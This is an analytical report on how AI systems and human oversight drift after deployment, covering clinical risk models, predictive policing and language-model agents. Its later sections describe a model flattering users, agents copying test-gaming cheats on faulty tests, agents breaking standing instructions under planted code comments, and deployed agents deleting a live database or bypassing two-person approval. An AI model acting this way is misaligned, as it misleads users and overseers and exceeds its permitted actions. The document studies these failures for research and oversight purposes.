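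The same problem occurs with AI agents, whose interfaces often list every step they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer even though a person was supervising. In another of the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

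For the last study, the researchers built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though a study of only 12 people could have missed a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A team that measured only speed or user satisfaction would have judged the new screen a success.

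A 2023 study cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and a good decision earns money. An explanation probably helps when it makes the answer easier to check and does harm when it only makes the answer sound plausible. For example, a link to the payslip behind an income figure lets a reviewer verify the figure in seconds, while a statement that it "matches available records" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

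The EDPS checklist recommends showing confidence scores, but the pooled experiments in the previous section found no significant average benefit from them. Scores also mislead auditors when the system is confident but wrong, because seeing "98% certain" beside one of the agency's six hidden errors gives an auditor a reason to move on. It therefore makes sense to use confidence to choose cases for review but hide it from the people doing the random audit. An organisation that shows scores should check them against its own past cases, where outputs marked 90% certain should be right about 90% of the time.

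The MASAI trial showed radiologists the AI's risk scores because Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to be more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The good overall results suggest that showing the scores did no serious harm, though the trial did not compare readers with and without them. Readers also judged each image before seeing the AI's marks, an order that did not help doctors in the heart-sound experiment. An organisation should try both orders with its own reviewers.

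### Testing with seeded errors

A review step needs to be tested as a whole before launch, because good reviewers and a good AI can still work badly together. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Testing the doctors and the model separately would not have shown how little the doctors gained from using it.

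Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Many countries require a system that projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately tells them it was a test. In the US programme described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would make operators distrust the machine. Immediate feedback partly addresses this by showing operators which failures were artificial.

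The seeded errors have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible flaws in the projected images could make the system less effective. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, the first planted errors were so basic that the AI models caught them all, and making good ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The best source is probably the AI's own past errors, taken from cases where the right answer is now known. Using old cases also means that no one is harmed if a reviewer misses an error.

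A test should also include correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used clean copies of papers to count false alarms, and put only a few errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in each altered copy. Tests should seed few errors because people catch more of them when they are common. The agency's 30 audited cases normally contain about one error every two days. Adding one seeded error a day would roughly triple the error rate, and the agency would probably overestimate the catch rate.

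The test should count the errors that reviewers correct, not just those they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they changed their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). An organisation that counted only disagreement would overestimate how much review improves decisions.

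*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring the whole process by planting flaws across all of an agent's activity and counting those that neither the automatic monitors nor the human reviewers find. The agency's reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, but the process as a whole catches only about 11 of 20, or 56%, before the audit. To measure this lower rate, the agency must plant errors before the deferral step.

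The number of seeded errors determines how precise the estimate is. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for the true catch rate, is:

| Seeded errors | Caught | True catch rate probably between |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% and 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% and 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% and 70% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% and 67% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% and 65% |

Twenty seeded errors are enough to reveal a very low catch rate, but little else. About 100 give an estimate of the catch rate within 10 percentage points, which is a reasonable minimum for a decision to launch. Halving that margin takes four times as many. Detecting a difference between two screens with catch rates of 60% and 80% takes about 80 seeded errors per screen. These figures are for the team as a whole, and comparing individual reviewers would require that many for each person.

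To include 100 seeded errors at the 14% error rate found in deferred cases, the agency would need a test of about 714 cases. At 4 minutes each, they would take one reviewer 48 hours, or eight days' work. The agency could also use the 614 correct cases to measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct decisions. If reviewers changed 12 of them, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3.4%. After launch, adding two seeded errors a day to the deferred cases would take only 8 more minutes of daily review and provide a new set of 100 every ten weeks.

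The organisation should set the pass mark before it sees the results. MASAI's researchers decided in advance that they could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The interim figure was 6.1, so they continued. If the agency wants to be confident that its reviewers catch at least 60% of errors, the reviewers need to catch about 70 of the 100 seeded errors. If they catch only 62, the agency can't be confident of that and should change the screen, workload or training, then test again with new errors.

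## How predictive models drift

A hospital's predictive model can break a constraint on its error rate two years after launch, even if none of its parameters have changed. The model still gives the same patient the same score, but its error rate is an average over many patients, so it also depends on which patients arrive and what happens to them.

Suppose a model misses 5% of cases of a disease in otherwise healthy patients and 20% in patients who have several other illnesses. If one in five patients with the disease has other illnesses, the model misses 8% of cases overall. If that share rises to three in five, the model misses 14%. A hospital with a 10% limit on missed cases would then breach it, even though the model works as well as before for each group of patients.

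### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the cases a model meets, or in how their features relate to outcomes, compared with its training data. Let *X* stand for what the model receives about a patient, such as age and blood results, and *Y* for the outcome it predicts, such as death within 30 days. P(*X*) describes how common each set of inputs is, P(*Y*) how common the outcome is, and P(*Y* | *X*) how likely the outcome is for a patient with given inputs. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses this notation to separate three kinds of shift:

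- Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*), the mix of patients. In the first wave of Covid-19, for example, one hospital performed fewer planned operations and its surgical patients were sicker, according to *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*.
- Label shift is a change in P(*Y*), the frequency of the outcome. A vaccine might make an infection rarer without changing the symptoms of those who still catch it.
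- Concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the outcome to expect from the same inputs. A better treatment might halve the death rate among patients whose age, diagnosis and blood results are the same as before.

Under pure covariate shift, the right prediction for each patient stays the same, so a model that was right about every kind of patient would remain right. Real models usually fit common kinds of patients better than rare ones, so they get worse when the rare ones become common. Concept drift is more serious because it makes even a perfect model wrong, and no one can detect the problem using data from before the change.

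Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. When surgical patients are sicker, more of them die, so P(*Y*) changes along with P(*X*). Record-keeping can also change. Anaesthetists at the same hospital began to record more often a standard grade of how sick each patient was, and they continued after the mix of patients had almost returned to normal. This permanently changed the model's inputs.

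### When an illness becomes rarer

Label shift can make a test's positive results much less reliable without affecting the test itself. Take a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. For every 1,000 patients, it gives these results:

| | 10% of patients are ill | 2% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
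| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 50% | 16% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The share of positive results that are correct is the test's positive predictive value. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, it equals:

*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

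If the illness becomes rarer in only one group, a positive result would be right about one time in six in that group and half the time in the other. The group where the illness became rarer would then get far more needless follow-up for each real case found. As with the lender's model in the first section, the test would still meet a constraint on error rates, but it would fail a constraint that positive results be equally reliable across groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* also proves that a useful model cannot give groups equal rates of positive results both before and after such a shift, unless the changes in the groups offset each other exactly.

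Label shift affected a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses nationwide to predict which primary care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the score's original formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans and counted the tenth with the highest risk as flagged. Between the first and last years of the study, the frequency of hospitalization or death fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among flagged patients, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, yet overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years.

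The formula above gives a positive predictive value of about 15% from the change in frequency alone, so label shift explains most of the decline. The score always flags the same share of patients, so when fewer people have the outcome, more of the flags are false. Some of the false alarms may also have been patients who were really ill but avoided hospitals during the pandemic. A veteran who needed a hospital bed but stayed at home and survived would count as a false alarm.

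The VA also tracked the share of flagged patients who received palliative care, which eases the symptoms of serious illness. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Among those recipients, however, the proportion who were false alarms rose from 61% to 69% over the same period. Managers who watched only the first figure would have had no reason to suspect that the "high-risk" group had changed.

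### How an average hides unfairness

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose software misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it, whatever their group, and a minority makes up one tenth of those patients. If the minority's miss rate doubles to 20% and everyone else's stays the same, the overall rate rises only to 11% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%).

If the hospital investigates only when the overall rate passes 12%, the minority's rate could reach 30% before anyone looks. A small improvement for everyone else, from 10% to 8.9%, would hide a doubling of the minority's rate. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes a way to audit clinical models for fairness, points out that few researchers have used methods for detecting this kind of change in clinical AI.

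*Emerging algorithmic bias*, the study of veterans' surgery described in the first section, is one of the few to have measured fairness drift over a long period. The researchers trained models on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed the models through nearly 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. None of the models used race as an input.

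At launch, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, which opened a new gap that a fairness test at launch could not have detected. The readmission model lost more accuracy overall, but the difference between Black and white patients stayed about the same. The size of a model's overall decline is therefore a poor guide to whether the decline is fair.

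The researchers also tested versions of the models that they updated whenever predicted risks stopped matching actual outcomes across all patients. For readmission, the updates restored overall accuracy and brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to nearly its original size. For deaths, the updates only slowed the growth of that gap. For pneumonia, they made the model more accurate for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them or affect the gap between women and men.

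These updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's scores without relearning how the inputs relate to the outcome. An adjustment applied to everyone generally keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't help much if the model has started to rank one group's patients badly. The updates also relied mostly on men's results, because women made up about 9% of patients.

Full retraining might do better, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining models of prolonged opioid use improved their overall performance but did not eliminate disparities for high-risk groups, such as patients previously exposed to opioids.

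The gap between groups can also shrink because a model has become worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updating the model helped men more than women and kept the gap from narrowing. Under a constraint that limited only the gap, the deteriorating model would have looked better than the updated one. Setting a minimum standard for each group as well is therefore safer.

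The study was exploratory and tested many trends at once, so any single result could be a fluke. Its evidence that fairness and overall accuracy can change separately is stronger, because the pattern appeared in several models.

### The Pennsylvania cancer model

At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a model estimates each cancer patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, it prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for treatment and end-of-life care. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, analysed 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020:

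| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who died within 180 days that the model had flagged | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Share of appointments flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Share of appointments held remotely | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Share of appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

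Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in both periods, but patients used care differently. In the later period, the model predicted an average risk of 1.5% for patients with no recent laboratory tests and 14.0% for those with some. This difference probably made sense before the pandemic, if doctors ordered fewer tests for healthier patients. But once sick patients also started to skip tests, a missing result became a weaker sign of low risk. So the inputs changed, and how they related to patients' risk probably changed too.

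Missing tests probably don't explain the whole fall in average predicted risk. The share of appointments without the tests rose by 6.4 percentage points, and their predicted risk was 12.5 points lower than that of other appointments, which would reduce the average by about 0.8 points. The average actually fell by 2.2 points. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured changes in how sick the patients were may have contributed.

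Staff discovered the decline in a routine check, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Parikh told the reporter that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. The article says the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, but that number seems to be the fall in flagged appointments. The share of deaths the model flagged fell by 16.5 points.

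Two common performance measures would have given little warning. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports no marked decline in calibration (the match between predicted and actual risks) or discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk). The model still ranked patients roughly correctly, but more of those who died fell below the 10% threshold.

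Doctors in Pennsylvania were also badly placed to notice the problem, because when the model failed to prompt them, they had no output to question or override. *Emerging algorithmic bias* mentions a sepsis model that had the opposite problem early in the pandemic. Its alerts rose by 43%, which staff could hardly miss, and it was out of use for a time.

The scores began to recover towards the end of 2020, presumably as patients returned to normal care. A model retrained only on data from mid-2020 might therefore fit a situation that was already ending.

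### When a model's outputs shape its data

People's responses to a model can change the data later used to judge or retrain it. Predictive policing is the best-known example of this feedback loop. *FairSense* (2025) describes how a model predicts crime hotspots from past records and the police send more officers there. Those officers discover more crime, which goes into the records and makes the model more likely to pick the same places again.

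For example, suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 51 recorded incidents and the other has 49. Each day, the police patrol only the district with more records and find five crimes there. After 30 days, the first district has 201 records and the second still has 49. Judging by these records, about 80% of crime happens in the first district, but the police never patrolled the second during that time.

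*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proves that a system that learns from the crimes police discover can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public weakens the effect but does not remove it. The paper also shows that changing the data fed into the system can prevent the problem, for example by giving a discovered crime less weight the more likely police were to be there.

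*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran simulations with crime data from Baltimore and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios but not all. When crime patterns changed during a simulation, police attention sometimes moved to different neighbourhoods, and the racial group that received the most attention changed too.

In medicine, a feedback loop can make a wrong prediction look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains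 the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data won't show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

A correct prediction can also look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and 50 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. An auditor who compares the flags with the outcomes will count only 20 correct warnings, although 50 were correct. The model will appear less accurate as doctors prevent more of the cases it predicts.

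Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the model never got worse. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent positive predictive value differed from its true value by about 65%, and its apparent sensitivity by about 40%. A hospital might respond by abandoning a good model. Retraining could be just as harmful. If patients with warning signs were safe only because doctors had treated them, the new model might learn that the signs are harmless.

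Ansari and colleagues propose correcting for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it depends on knowing why some patients were treated and others were not, and hospital records may not fully show those reasons.

### What missing oversight causes

When an unsupervised model drifts at a hospital, the lack of supervision is usually not the cause. In Pennsylvania, a doctor who carefully checked every score could not have stopped patients from skipping blood tests, and no reviewer at the VA could have kept the rate of hospital admissions constant.

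Oversight mainly affects how long the harm lasts. In the earlier example of a minority whose miss rate doubles, suppose 1,000 people in that group have the disease each year. The change then causes 100 extra missed diagnoses a year. A hospital that fixes the problem within three months would have about 25 extra missed diagnoses, compared with 300 if it took three years. This benefit is calculated from assumed numbers, since none of these studies compared hospitals that monitored their models with hospitals that did not.

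Feedback loops are an exception, because a lack of oversight can help cause them. The police in the two-district example create the false pattern by going only where the model sends them. A commander could weaken the loop and help reveal it by sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts. The hospital in the ECMO example could break its loop by letting doctors offer the treatment to patients below the cutoff when they had good reason to expect a benefit.

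Monitoring can miss problems if the person in charge of it looks at the wrong numbers. The updated models in the veterans' surgery study had regular monitoring for ten years, but it tracked only the results for all patients combined, and some of the gaps between groups remained. Reviewers of individual cases can't catch such gaps, which show up only in counts over many patients, as with the head scans in the first section.

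## How language models and AI agents drift

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is less predictable than a risk score with fixed parameters, because its answer also depends on all the text it has been given. It can drift from an ethical constraint because its developer updates it or the organisation using it trains it further. It can also drift with no change to its parameters, when it works as an agent on a long task or reads other agents' work.

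### Updates by the developer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, so the update moved a system already in use away from a written constraint.

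The cause was how OpenAI rewarded the model during training. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not quantify each change's contribution.

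OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, ordinary users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had responded well. The trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had pushed the model towards flattery.

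By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also admitted that it did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail. An organisation whose staff relied on ChatGPT that weekend would have had little warning that their work might need rechecking.

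### Further training by the deployer

Organisations often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can unexpectedly make the model behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

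In control experiments, Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. They suggest that the apparent intent matters, because an assistant that secretly adds flaws to a customer's code is behaving maliciously, and the model may learn the malice along with the code.

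Researchers have since looked for this general character inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to a persona and blocks it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona pattern to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. Both results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model, although researchers still dispute the cause.

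Betley and colleagues cite other teams that produced the same effect with subtly harmful medical or legal advice instead of code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its old advice to patients would still be unlikely to see so large an effect from a few mistakes in that advice. In one experiment that Betley and colleagues describe, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. Most of the training sets were also at least partly artificial.

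However, reading the training data is not a complete safeguard. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The finding matters to organisations that train one model on another's output.

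How much a model changes also depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their score is:

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway from its starting rate to the worst possible rate. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the harm came from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself. The ranking of models is less certain, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, Ministral also lost some general ability, and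 the training method may have had less effect on Qwen's unusual design.

A low average can hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Most researchers use the same eight questions, one of which asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. Averaged across the eight models, these questions detected no misalignment after training on insecure code, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. An organisation that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test the conduct its constraints cover, including conduct unrelated to the training task.

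### Long use without any change to the model

A language model writes each response from its *context*, the text it has received and produced so far. The deployer's instructions usually come first, but after hours of work they may be a few hundred words among many thousands, alongside files, messages and the agent's own earlier actions. The model has no separate mechanism that gives the instructions priority, so conflicting text later in the context can outweigh them. Researchers call the result goal drift.

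Forgetting alone does not explain drift. In experiments from 2025, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them towards a competing one. The agents were more likely to abandon a goal that conflicted with values they had learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in more realistic software projects in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*.

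The researchers gave three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. Each agent then handled 12 programming requests in random order. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a notice about a legal investigation. They ran each experiment ten times per model and checked after every request whether the new code broke the instruction.

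| Standing instruction | Comments argued for | Result under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Export users' records with personal details | Privacy | GPT-5 mini broke it almost every time, and Haiku often |
| Remove personal details first | Usefulness of the data | Grok broke it; the others almost never did |
| Write passwords into the code | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke it increasingly often |
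| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Little drift |
| Skip repeated login checks to save time | Security | GPT-5 mini rose to 100% by the ninth request; the others stayed low |
| Repeat the login check every time | Speed | Little drift |

The models drifted mainly towards privacy and security, probably because training had taught them to value both. A security engineer would approve of many of the violations, but someone able to edit the files could exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate order. Drift also does not always go in the safer direction. Grok exported personal details against instructions and told the user that it was doing so to preserve data for other models.

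The requests came in random order, so violations did not grow just because the later tasks were harder. It is less clear whether length alone causes drift, because the persuasive comments also piled up as the work went on. Without those comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok still broke the password instruction more often over time, but a second check found no sign that they had planned to, so these may have been ordinary mistakes. The evidence is therefore stronger for accumulated pressure than for the passage of time.

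*Agent Drift* gives much more precise figures for long use, but they all come from simulation. In its 847 workflows, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5%. The simulation involved no real agents, and even the "expert" judgments of what was correct were synthetic. The figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not a sound basis for deciding how often to restart an agent.

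### Influence from other agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read what their teammates have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. The total counts each agent once per round played, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could respond honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

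Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

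Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Removing the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that. A human reviewer who approves agents' work without reading it could also give a cheat the same mark of acceptance.

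Warnings worked if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

The habit mostly ended with the conversation, which makes sense because the model itself had not changed. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% in the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

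Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid put one cheater into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The models differed sharply. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This result may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly. A hospital might create a similar situation with software that rejects any discharge summary without a follow-up date, even for patients who need no follow-up. An agent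 that invented a date would pass the check, and other agents could copy that approach.

### Do AI values decay by themselves?

In 2025, two papers proposed a much more general explanation. Fadli (2025), in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, argues that AI systems drift from their intended goals unless someone continually corrects them, much as heat spreads through a closed room. The quantity that is supposed to grow is "ethical entropy". If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a system pursues goal *i*, its ethical entropy is:

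*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

This is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It does not measure whether the goals are good. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, applies it to five types of response, which leads to some odd scores:

| A model's responses to a prompt | Ethical entropy |
|---|---|
| Always helpful and in line with the user's values | 0 |
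| Always helpful but against the user's values | 0 |
| Half good answers, half appropriate refusals | 0.69 |
| All five types equally often | 1.61 (the maximum) |

A consistently harmful model gets a perfect score, but one that behaves well in two different ways scores about 0.70, the average for the less-aligned models in Fadli's tests.

Fadli's main equation also assumes much of what it is meant to prove, that entropy must grow. It sets entropy's rate of change equal to "entropy production", which can never be negative, minus "alignment work", so entropy cannot fall without alignment work. The supporting theorem applies only to models whose parameters are still changing in training, not to deployed models with fixed parameters, such as those in Saebo's and Vaid's experiments. To validate the theory, Fadli simulated the equation with values chosen to represent a model with 7 billion parameters,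 rather than testing an actual language model.

The second paper did classify real responses, and found that models with more safety training had lower entropy, averaging 0.12. This result only compares models, so Fadli studied change over time by simulating 1,000 steps, assuming that the less-aligned models produced entropy at a constant rate. The reported rate of 0.013 per step would add 13 over the full run, about eight times the maximum possible entropy. The models with more safety training showed almost no drift. Fadli credits this to continuing alignment work, but calculates that work by subtracting the drift he observed from the rate he assumed for the other models.

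Experiments with real agents also fit a universal law poorly. Under such a law, agents would drift wherever correction is absent, but Haiku rarely broke its instructions until the comments put pressure on it, and GPT-5 mini drifted readily towards security but hardly at all away from it. It is reasonable to claim, more modestly than Fadli does, that one test at launch cannot guarantee good conduct later. But an organisation that believed in steady decay might just schedule regular corrections, when it would do better to look for what is pushing its system in a particular direction.

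### From laboratory agents to hospitals and courts

Of these cases, only the GPT-4o update happened in a product in ordinary use. The other evidence comes from experiments, mostly on code, and none tested an agent working in a hospital or a court.

Deployed agents have broken explicit limits. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 reported incidents. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database while under orders to change nothing. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. These incidents show that the danger is real, but they do not show that the agents had drifted, because nobody had measured their earlier behavior. Collections of incidents also leave out the times agents worked properly, so they cannot be used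 to calculate a failure rate.

Wang and colleagues point out that safety tests usually fix the user's role and do not vary what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, or whether anyone could undo the result. These conditions differ greatly between a coding experiment and a hospital ward. A clinician who reads each draft may stop a bad action early, and pressure has little chance to build up on an assistant that starts a new conversation for every patient. Drift may therefore be slower on a ward than in Saebo's experiments.

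Drift could also be harder to detect. Saebo and colleagues could find a violation by searching the code for a single setting, but no such search can show whether an insurer's agent let a doctor decide whether to refuse care. Court work is also difficult because the documents an agent reads come mostly from people who are trying to persuade. Researchers planted the comments that influenced the coding agents, but in a lawsuit each side would have its own reasons to write similar ones.

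## How the human check weakens over time

An organisation can drift from its ethical constraints without changing its software or written rules if its reviewers change how they work. The Ethics Centre gives the example of a manager who avoids a hard conversation by using AI to draft performance feedback. This breaks no rule but makes it harder to tell who made the judgment. The article is an opinion piece without data. There is better evidence that reviewers can stop paying attention or lose their skills, and that organisations can gradually lower their requirements for the review.

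### Approving by habit

AI coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command. Most requests are harmless, so users learn they can safely click "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Because so many requests are harmless, a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

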